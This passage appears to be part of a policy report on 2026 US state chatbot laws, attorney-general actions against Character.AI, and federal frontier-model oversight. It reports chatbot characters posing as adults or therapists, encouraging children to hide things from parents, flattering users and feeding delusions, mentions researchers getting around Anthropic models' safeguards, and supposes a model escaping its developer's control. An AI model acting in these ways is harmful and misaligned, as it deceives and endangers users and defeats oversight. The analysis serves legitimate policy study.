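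| Washington | Those that sustain a relationship | Companies must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user |

Connecticut's rule is the most useful for frontier oversight because it requires a company to consider what its chatbot is capable of. The practical way to find out is to try to make the chatbot produce bad outputs, as frontier evaluators do when they check whether a model will help with a weapon. Most of the other states require "reasonable measures" against bad outputs, and a company can comply by installing a filter. Connecticut would gain from the testing only if its officials saw the tests or learned to run their own.

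### Who reads the reports

Oregon and Colorado require companies to report every year on how they handle users in crisis, but only Colorado requires them to send the reports to an official.

| | Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or audit | None | None in the legislature's summary of the act |
| Yearly report | The company posts it on a public website | The company sends it to the attorney general |
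| Rulemaking | None | The attorney general is writing rules |
| New work for officials | None | Writing the rules and reading the reports |
| Enforcer | No agency named | Attorney general |
| Private right to sue | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The House version of April 2026 named only the attorney general |

Oregon's bill originally required companies to send the reports to the Oregon Health Authority, but an amended text from the Oregon Legislative Assembly has them post the reports on a public website instead. Washington made the same change to the California model, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Journalists and researchers can read public reports more easily than reports in an agency's files, but no official has to read them, ask about them or notice when a company has not posted one.

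The final law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals and describe their protocols. It therefore relies on the same weak measure as California's SB 243. *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026) lists a "minimal fiscal impact" for the state, as one would expect of a law that assigns no agency any duties. The House committee on behavioral health approved the bill 8 to 0. Any expertise its members gained is unlikely to reach the people who would handle a bill on cyberattacks.

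Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's chatbot act on 29 May 2026. It requires companies to report to the attorney general (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The act also lets the attorney general ask for "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of a company's safeguards. A regulator with technical staff could use that wording to demand test results, such as how often a chatbot fails to recognize a suicidal message.

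Attorney General Phil Weiser chose to write chatbot rules partly because the act did not explain what the yearly report should contain, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The legislature did not require these rules, and his office added them to a set it already had to write for a second law, on software that influences important decisions about people. The same lawyers are therefore probably learning about two kinds of AI at once, although neither law deals with severe risks from frontier models.

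Colorado's chatbot rules draw partly on older law. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) explains that the office's authority to make the rules comes from the state's consumer protection act. To decide whether a company willfully ignored clear signs that a user was a child, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposes to draw on factors from its privacy rules. This applies a legal concept from privacy to chatbots, much as Italy's data protection authority did with Replika.

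The draft rules would not let a company rely only on asking users their age. The law firm Seyfarth reports that a company also could not rely on government identification alone, and would have to reconsider a user's age when new signals pointed to a different one. Companies would report their users' ages, how they estimated them, and the outcomes of crisis referrals. Data on outcomes would give officials more information than Oregon's count does.

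Business groups want the state to go more slowly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will appear shortly before they take effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the office later. The objection has some force because Weiser's second and final term is ending, and a successor will soon decide how to enforce the rules. The Chamber wants a delay of at least twelve months and a chance for companies to correct mistakes before they face penalties.

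NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked for objective criteria for chatbot safety. Someone in the department would have to develop and update those criteria, so the request is an argument for technical staff, whether or not NetChoice intended it.

Parents, by contrast, have pushed for a stronger act. It requires "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors and "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, and campaigners from the group Blue Rising think this wording leaves too much to the companies. In October, they stood beside Weiser and called on legislators to strengthen the act in 2027 (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*).

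### Google and the spread of similar bills

Colorado's act began as one of six bills that resembled each other closely. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six followed the structure of Oregon's bill but changed it in ways that favored companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service.
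- The bills limited lawsuits by users, and the strictest let only the attorney general enforce them.
- They narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's, for example, covered only an account holder who is a minor, which could leave out children who use a chatbot without an account.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a Google representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply whole bills and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support. The group's newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* makes the same accusation about Colorado in its headline. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress,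 an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill. Bagchi said Google works with lawmakers on one provision at a time and has been "consistent on what they want to see."

The evidence suggests coordination but does not establish that Google wrote the bills. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. The bills would also be similar if Bagchi's explanation is right, because a company that asks six legislatures for the same exemption will get similar wording. States also copy each other without help from lobbyists. Oregon's definition of a companion has the same three parts as New York's.

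Five of the six states, all but Arizona, had companion chatbot laws by September. Nebraska's bill had seemed likely to die in committee, but the state enacted its chatbot rules through another bill.

Leaving enforcement to the attorney general, as TechNet's coalition wanted in California, builds state capacity only if the legislature pays for the lawyers. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce such laws and often have to ask for money. Without that money, neither officials nor plaintiffs' lawyers will learn much.

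### The exemptions and the link to frontier developers

The exemption for chatbots inside other services matters most for whether enforcing these laws helps states oversee frontier AI. Transformer notes that it could exempt companies such as Meta and Google. An attorney general enforcing a law with this exemption would receive reports from small companion apps, and perhaps from OpenAI about ChatGPT, but could learn little about Meta and Google, which also build some of the most capable models.

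A narrow definition has a similar effect. General-purpose assistants may fall outside Oregon's and New York's definitions. Colorado's definition covers systems that primarily simulate human conversation and are open to the public, so it should include ChatGPT. Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have similarly broad wording. Tobey and colleagues report that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots with business or other narrow uses, but these exemptions matter little for frontier oversight, because a regulator would learn little about frontier models from an airline's customer-service bot.

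The industry mainly argues that general-purpose assistants are a different product from companion chatbots. Ambrose, who writes for the technology policy think tank ITIF, complains that most bills treat them like systems designed to simulate a relationship. One federal bill on companions would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Apple's Siri. Ambrose thinks this burdens companies whose products carry little risk of emotional dependence, and prefers bills that sort chatbots into tiers. The federal bill's sponsor has since added tiers in a second version.

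This is a reasonable objection to applying one set of rules to everything, but a weaker reason to exempt assistants altogether, partly because of facts Ambrose cites. Anthropic found that health and wellness was the biggest reason people turned to Claude, and a Stanford study found that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice. Ambrose would put extra restrictions on assistants that have not met standards for handling these conversations safely. People who can test models would then have to judge whether an assistant met the standards.

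Google separates chatbots from frontier AI more sharply. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* argues that chatbots raise social and consumer safety issues "distinct from the national security issues" of the most advanced models, and that the federal government can handle chatbots by using and amending existing laws. Google proposes a special regulator for frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by dividing harms this way, Google steers lawmakers toward some harms and away from others.

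The special regulator that Google proposes might do more for frontier oversight than any chatbot law. But most of the experience gained from regulating chatbots would not carry over, because the officials who dealt with Gemini's effect on teenagers would have no part in overseeing the model behind it.

### Utah's office

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in March 2024, and the office opened that July under director Zach Boyd (StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*). Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* describes Utah's approach as "state capacity building," experimentation and targeted consumer protection, in contrast to states that impose broad duties on companies.

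The office runs a research program called the learning laboratory. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), the office chooses topics, studies their risks and benefits, works with companies to find out whether existing or proposed rules would work, and then produces findings and recommendations.

Companies join partly because the office can offer them temporary relief from the law. A company that worries its product might break a rule can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement with the office and any other agency concerned. The agreement can give the company time to fix a violation before it is penalized, limit its fines, and require it to compensate harmed users. In 2026 the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* added a second kind of agreement, which clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI product.

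National Law Review lists three companies with mitigation agreements. ElizaChat makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, Dentacor helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic automates part of refilling prescriptions.

The agreements give the office information that an ordinary regulator would have to demand. At the launch, a representative of a company working on AI for mental health told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more it showed the government, the better its chance "to shape policy." But companies that teach officials about a technology also influence the rules for it. The office also learns only about companies that want something from it. None of the three companies is a frontier developer, so officials have gained experience with health apps but have had little reason to study the models those apps run on.

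### From the laboratory to HB 452

Mental health was an early concern for the office, and its agreement with ElizaChat let it examine a working product. In 2025 the legislature passed HB 452, making Utah one of the first three states to regulate mental health chatbots, along with Nevada and Illinois.

Ambrose, who opposes many chatbot bills, recommends this one as a model. It calls for licensed therapists to help develop and review a chatbot, and for the company to follow clinical best practices. It also calls for testing to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed human.

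That comparison is a useful legal concept because frontier evaluators often make a similar one, measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine or a textbook. Both tests need a human or non-AI baseline and a way to measure the difference. But HB 452 applies the comparison to therapy and calls for therapists as its experts. A state testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could reuse the form of the test but would need different experts.

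The order of events suggests that the office's work contributed to the law. Utah had an office studying mental health apps when its legislators wrote rules for them, while most states wrote theirs without one. It is harder to tell how much of the text came from the office rather than from therapists, companies or lawmakers. In a 2025 interview with Edinger for Government Technology, Boyd expected the legislature to address deepfakes and AI companions next, and advised other states to involve politicians from the start.

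### HB 286 and the White House

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, tried to combine child protection and frontier safety in one law. His bill, HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, would have applied only to developers of the largest models. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required them to publish a public safety plan, a child protection plan and summaries of their risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers. Developers would also have had to report serious safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article supporting the bill.

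Utah's HB 286 came closer than any other state bill to what supporters of carry-over want. It would have required each developer it covered to explain publicly how it managed both kinds of risk, and it would have protected employees who reported hidden failures in either area. California, by contrast, put the two subjects in separate laws. HB 286 would not have created a new agency, but staff at Utah's existing AI office could have learned to read the plans.

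The sponsor's announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, cites 90 percent support for the bill among Utah voters. A House committee approved it unanimously. PYMNTS describes the bill as limited in scope, with penalties capped at $1 million.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, calling the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, and had not suggested changes that would make it acceptable. The letter gave no legal reason. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that it surprised people who had read President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which appeared to spare child safety laws.

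The Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, put up digital billboards in downtown Salt Lake City aimed at David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). Mintz quotes a joint letter in which Republican state lawmakers objected to federal pressure on Utah and other states. The bill still died on the House floor without a vote, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

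The bill combined the two subjects so that the popularity of child safety would help pass the frontier rules. Instead, the White House's opposition to rules for frontier developers also stopped the child protection plans. Fiefia might have met the same opposition with a bill on frontier models alone, so the child safety provisions may not have hurt the bill's chances. But they were not enough to pass it, even in a Republican state with a Republican sponsor.

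A separate bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, dealt with chatbots that simulate relationships and feelings. It was still moving quickly through the legislature while HB 286 sat on the House floor, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*.

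## State attorneys general and Character.AI

Many state attorneys general began pursuing chatbot companies under general consumer protection law, before they had chatbot laws to enforce. They went furthest against Character.AI, an app where people create AI characters and talk to them. Over two years, a family sued the company, several states investigated it, Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued it, and it then went bankrupt. During the bankruptcy, 42 attorneys general tried to stop it from selling its users' conversations.

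### The first lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had recently hired both of them and licensed the company's technology.

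Illinois and several other states then opened investigations and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) reports that the states allege characters posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use drugs, commit crimes and hide what they saw from their parents.

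Character.AI made its largest safety change before any state sued it. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In early 2026 it settled several lawsuits by families who blamed it for teenagers' suicides and self-harm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

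### What an attorney general can do

Attorneys general are their states' chief lawyers, and voters elect most of them. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and these statutes can cover chatbots without mentioning AI. A company that markets a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its records suggest otherwise may be deceiving its customers, just as a carmaker does when it hides a fault in a car.

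A case usually develops in four steps:

1. The office sends a civil investigative demand. State AG Report's *Democratic AGs Urge SCOTUS to Back States' Investigative Authority* describes it as a subpoena that officials issue while they investigate a possible violation of state law. The company has to produce documents or answer questions, although the office normally needs a court order to punish a refusal.
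2. Other states join. According to Birdsong (2026), a lawyer in a firm's regulatory investigations practice, some companies first hear from a single state, while others first learn from outside counsel that a coalition is already coordinating. The states can then divide the reading and the legal research.
3. The office sues or negotiates. A court can order penalties and repayments and can also tell the company to change its conduct.
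4. The settlement sets terms for the future. The company may have to report regularly to the states or pay an independent monitor to check its compliance. The national opioid settlements with three large drug distributors, for example, provided for a monitor of the companies' controls on suspicious orders.

A consumer-deception investigation gives state officials more access to a company's records than most of the new chatbot laws do. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot demand documents from a developer under SB 53, but the state's attorney general can investigate a developer for deceiving consumers. If OpenAI told its customers that it had tested a model for dangerous capabilities when it had not, an attorney general could ask for the test results.

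This power has two limits for frontier oversight. Officials can demand existing records but normally cannot run their own tests on a model. They also need a possible violation of state law, which in consumer cases means something the company did to consumers. If a developer uses a dangerous model only in-house, it has no customers to deceive, so consumer protection law barely applies.

State officials had these powers long before companion chatbots existed. If they use those powers on frontier models, chatbot regulation will have given them experience and precedents, but not legal authority.

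### Kentucky goes first

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot and a sign that attorneys general had moved from inquiries to enforcement. Coleman's lawyers focused partly on the characters' human-like design. Some other companies started changing their policies to prepare for investigations of their own.

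The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* describes the case as a civil enforcement action and names the company and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, as defendants. Suing the founders personally matters more now than it did in January, because a company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect the people who ran it.

Kentucky's investigators obtained internal company figures that dozens of other states could then use. When a coalition wrote to the bankruptcy court in October, it cited Kentucky's complaint as evidence that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). States could share findings about a frontier developer in the same way, which would help the many offices that could never investigate such a company alone.

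Pennsylvania followed in May with a suit over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The violation is unusually easy to document, since an investigator needs only an account and a few questions. It also falls under a rule that every state already has against pretending to hold a medical license.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

The legal concepts that could matter most for frontier models came from a private lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

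The company had argued that a chatbot's words are speech and that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive them. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a language model's output as speech. A final ruling that it is speech would affect much more than companion apps. If a state sued a developer because its model had explained how to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the state was punishing speech, and the state would then have to meet a much stricter constitutional test.

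Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective goods cause, sometimes even if the manufacturers were careful. Courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book cannot usually sue the publisher for making a defective product. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas in the conversations.

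This distinction helps anyone who wants to sue over a frontier model. They would have to claim that the developer built the model badly, not that the model expressed something objectionable. Courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, or whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the first test, a plaintiff could point to a safeguard that rival developers already use, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens.

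Conway also found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of reasonable care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm. Foreseeability may be easier to prove against a frontier developer than against a companion app. OpenAI has publicly placed some of its models in the "High capability" category for biology and chemistry, so it would have difficulty claiming in court that it had not considered the danger. A drawback is that the same rule could make companies reluctant to publish their assessments.

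The part of the ruling about Google has the widest implications beyond companion apps. Conway let Garcia pursue the claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it allegedly helped build its technology into the app. If other courts adopt that approach, a model's developer could be liable for harm caused by an app that another company built on the model. Most of the new chatbot laws apply only to the company that runs the app.

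The legal basis for all of this is weak. Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit, not whether the app was defective or had caused the death. As a trial judge's decision, her ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before a jury or an appeals court could consider it.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company wanted to sell all or nearly all its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so a buyer would get the app without taking on the lawsuits.

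The lawsuits and investigations had helped bring this about. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court declaration by the company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer. According to Dunayer, an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers or investors and received one proposal, which came to nothing. Those approached liked the product but thought its "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Dunayer was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already looked, but less reason to blame regulators if money had been the main problem. The overhang also included families' lawsuits, and nobody can say how much of it came from the states.

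Kentucky and Pennsylvania were now on the list of the company's 20 largest unsecured creditors. Bankruptcy law lets a state continue a case to enforce its consumer laws, but the state has to wait with the other creditors to collect money.

On 14 October, bankruptcy lawyers from the National Association of Attorneys General filed a notice of concerns on behalf of 40 attorneys general. One concern was that the company's limits on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them. A settlement with the states could have made those limits binding. Also in October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data.

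They had little success at first. A coalition formally objected to the auction rules, but on 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The company moved the auction from 23 November to 1 December and dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. But its standard contract for buyers included none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

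On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The signed contract included promises about user consent, age checks and dealings with the states, but those promises would expire when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer also wanted a court order that would let it receive the chats without asking users again and protect it from claims over past conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the $10 million deal set no privacy limits on the buyer.

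On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including exchanges about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The company had linked each chat to a profile and metadata such as the user's IP address, along with risk scores for users it had flagged. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The states argued that federal law also barred it from passing on data about children under 13 without parental permission.

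One of their complaints is about inspection power. The company had given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given the court or the states, even though some of the 42 law enforcement offices involved had been investigating it since the first lawsuit.

The court approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

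Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million bid for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The judge will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

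The states got part of what they wanted. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, which the exclusion should cover. It probably misses many children, because teenagers who claimed to be adults have adult accounts, and the 2025 ban on open-ended chat gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age. The buyer will receive adults' chats. The company says the buyer needs them so that people can keep using their accounts.

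The coalition had some practice at this. In June 2025, 28 attorneys general sued to stop the genetic-testing company 23andMe from auctioning the genetic data of 15 million customers in bankruptcy (Atkins, 2025, *States Sue To Block 23andMe From Selling DNA Data In Ch. 11*). *Breaking Barriers* (Kline) reports that state lawyers in such cases meet anything from a cold reception to outright opposition from the company and its creditors, and argues that they should take the lead on the public interest while federal agencies are under strain.

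Smirks and Pangs is also buying Character.AI's models, which the states hardly mentioned but which are the most worrying asset in the sale for frontier oversight. The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. These models may be of little use to anyone planning an attack, but a bankrupt frontier developer would have model weights to sell, and a bankruptcy judge's main task is to get a good price for creditors. The federal government can review foreign purchases on national security grounds. State lawyers who have now argued twice about data in bankruptcy court would at least know how to object quickly.

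### From self-harm to mass violence

The Character.AI cases were about children, emotional harm and privacy. Attorneys general have written jointly to larger AI companies about similar subjects, asking for protection against sexual conversations with children, against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, and against sexual images made with Grok. These letters put state offices in contact with companies that build frontier models, but they don't cover the risks that frontier oversight is meant to address.

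Florida's attorney general has gone further, accusing OpenAI of facilitating the mass shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the attorney general is also pushing for a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes.

A monitorship puts an outsider inside a company for a period to check its conduct and report on it. A monitor with access to OpenAI's safety records would probably see more than any state official does under California's or New York's frontier law. The proposed trigger is also broad enough to be useful, because the law could apply to a frontier model that helped someone break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, both of which are crimes. It would not cover every severe risk, however.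 If a model escaped its developer's control with no human criminal involved, it would be unclear whether a chatbot can participate in a crime on its own.

The Florida shooting also falls into a gap between existing laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks far larger than a shooting that killed two people, and chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide and sexual content.

Local prosecutors are interested in the same gap. On 3 December 2026, 21 members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The signers included all five New York City district attorneys. They cited a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, and asked companies for five things:

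- Block information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun.
- Switch to a crisis protocol when a user shows interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, and do not let the user undo it by calling the conversation role-play.
- Have people review high-risk conversations about firearms.
- Refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.
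- Publish firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The first two resemble the tests that frontier evaluators run for biological weapons. Referring threats to the police is close to incident reporting, except that the reports would be about users rather than the model's failures. It would also reduce users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about violent thoughts they never act on.

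The letters have no legal force, and district attorneys charge crimes but do not regulate products. The prosecutors asked for meetings. They noted that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of telling police about users who plan to hurt others, and for now the company does not have to adopt one.

### Staff and timing

Lawyers have done most of the states' work on Character.AI. They read company records and users' chats, compared them with the company's promises, and wrote court filings. Some large offices have specialists, such as those in the New York attorney general's Bureau of Internet and Technology, and any office can hire an expert witness. But expert witnesses leave when the case ends, and consumer cases rarely require anyone to measure what a model can do. The legal staff of the National Association of Attorneys General are a better example of lasting capacity, because they can serve dozens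 of states and move from one case to the next.

A case about a frontier model would need different evidence. To show that a model made a cyberattack possible, a state would have to establish what the attacker could have done without it, and the company's engineers would dispute the state's analysis. Small attorney general offices would depend on larger ones or on outside testers for this work. Florida's monitors would need the same technical skills, and a court would have to find qualified people who do not already work for the developers.

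The harder problem is timing, because the first state lawsuit came almost two years after Setzer died in February 2024. The investigations did influence the company before then, and fear of similar cases has changed other companies' policies, so enforcement can prevent some harm. But deterrence works best on companies that expect to survive long enough to pay penalties. The states finally faced Character.AI in bankruptcy court, where the company's largest assets were the conversations the states wanted to protect. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost more than any developer owns, so penalties and compensation afterwards would not make up for the lack of a check beforehand.

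## US federal oversight of frontier models in 2026

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began questioning chatbot companies in September 2025, but it had no role when the government acted on frontier models in June 2026. Intelligence, trade and cybersecurity officials led that action. They worried mainly about hacking, because the newest models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

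### Voluntary access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models."

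The same departments had to design a framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help them choose the trusted partners who will get it first. Officials get access before those partners do, so they could examine a model while its developer is still using it only in-house. China's chatbot filing system does not apply to models at that stage.

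The framework's weakness is that developers have to volunteer. The order also rules out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the framework would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

The order also draws its staff from security work. It directs the government's personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws. It does not mention the FTC or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing center, although the departments must consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

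The White House later outlined the framework to a few companies without publishing the details. IAPP reports that more than two dozen advocates, from both left and right, asked it to publish them. Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking skills, but it keeps state regulators and the EU's AI Office from reusing the method.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter," a notice that a company needs an export license for a particular item. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and required a license before any foreign person could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could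 get around the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities.

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The age checks that chatbot laws encourage would not have helped much, since an estimate of someone's age does not reveal their citizenship.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

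Mayer Brown doubts that either ground extends this far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the argument.

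On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let some trusted partners use Mythos 5. Most of these partners were US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness the researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that users regained access on 1 July.

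The episode showed that Washington could take a frontier model off the market worldwide within a day, without passing a new law. But an export license controls who may use a model and gives officials no right to test it. In this case, they had learned of the problem from a company. The license also targets foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the models.

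### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 and cited an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

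The two offices coordinate policy and advise the president but do not license products, so OpenAI could legally have refused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But Anthropic had lost two models to an export-control letter two weeks earlier, which probably made refusal look risky. OpenAI complied but told users that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default," as Cybersecurity Dive reports. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July.

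### Where the federal testers came from

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, almost a year before the first lawsuit against Character.AI. Lutnick gave it its current name and form in 2025. The Biden administration had placed the institute inside NIST, a laboratory that specializes in measurement. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested early versions of GPT-4. The institute's expertise therefore came from AI research and measurement science, not from chatbot enforcement.

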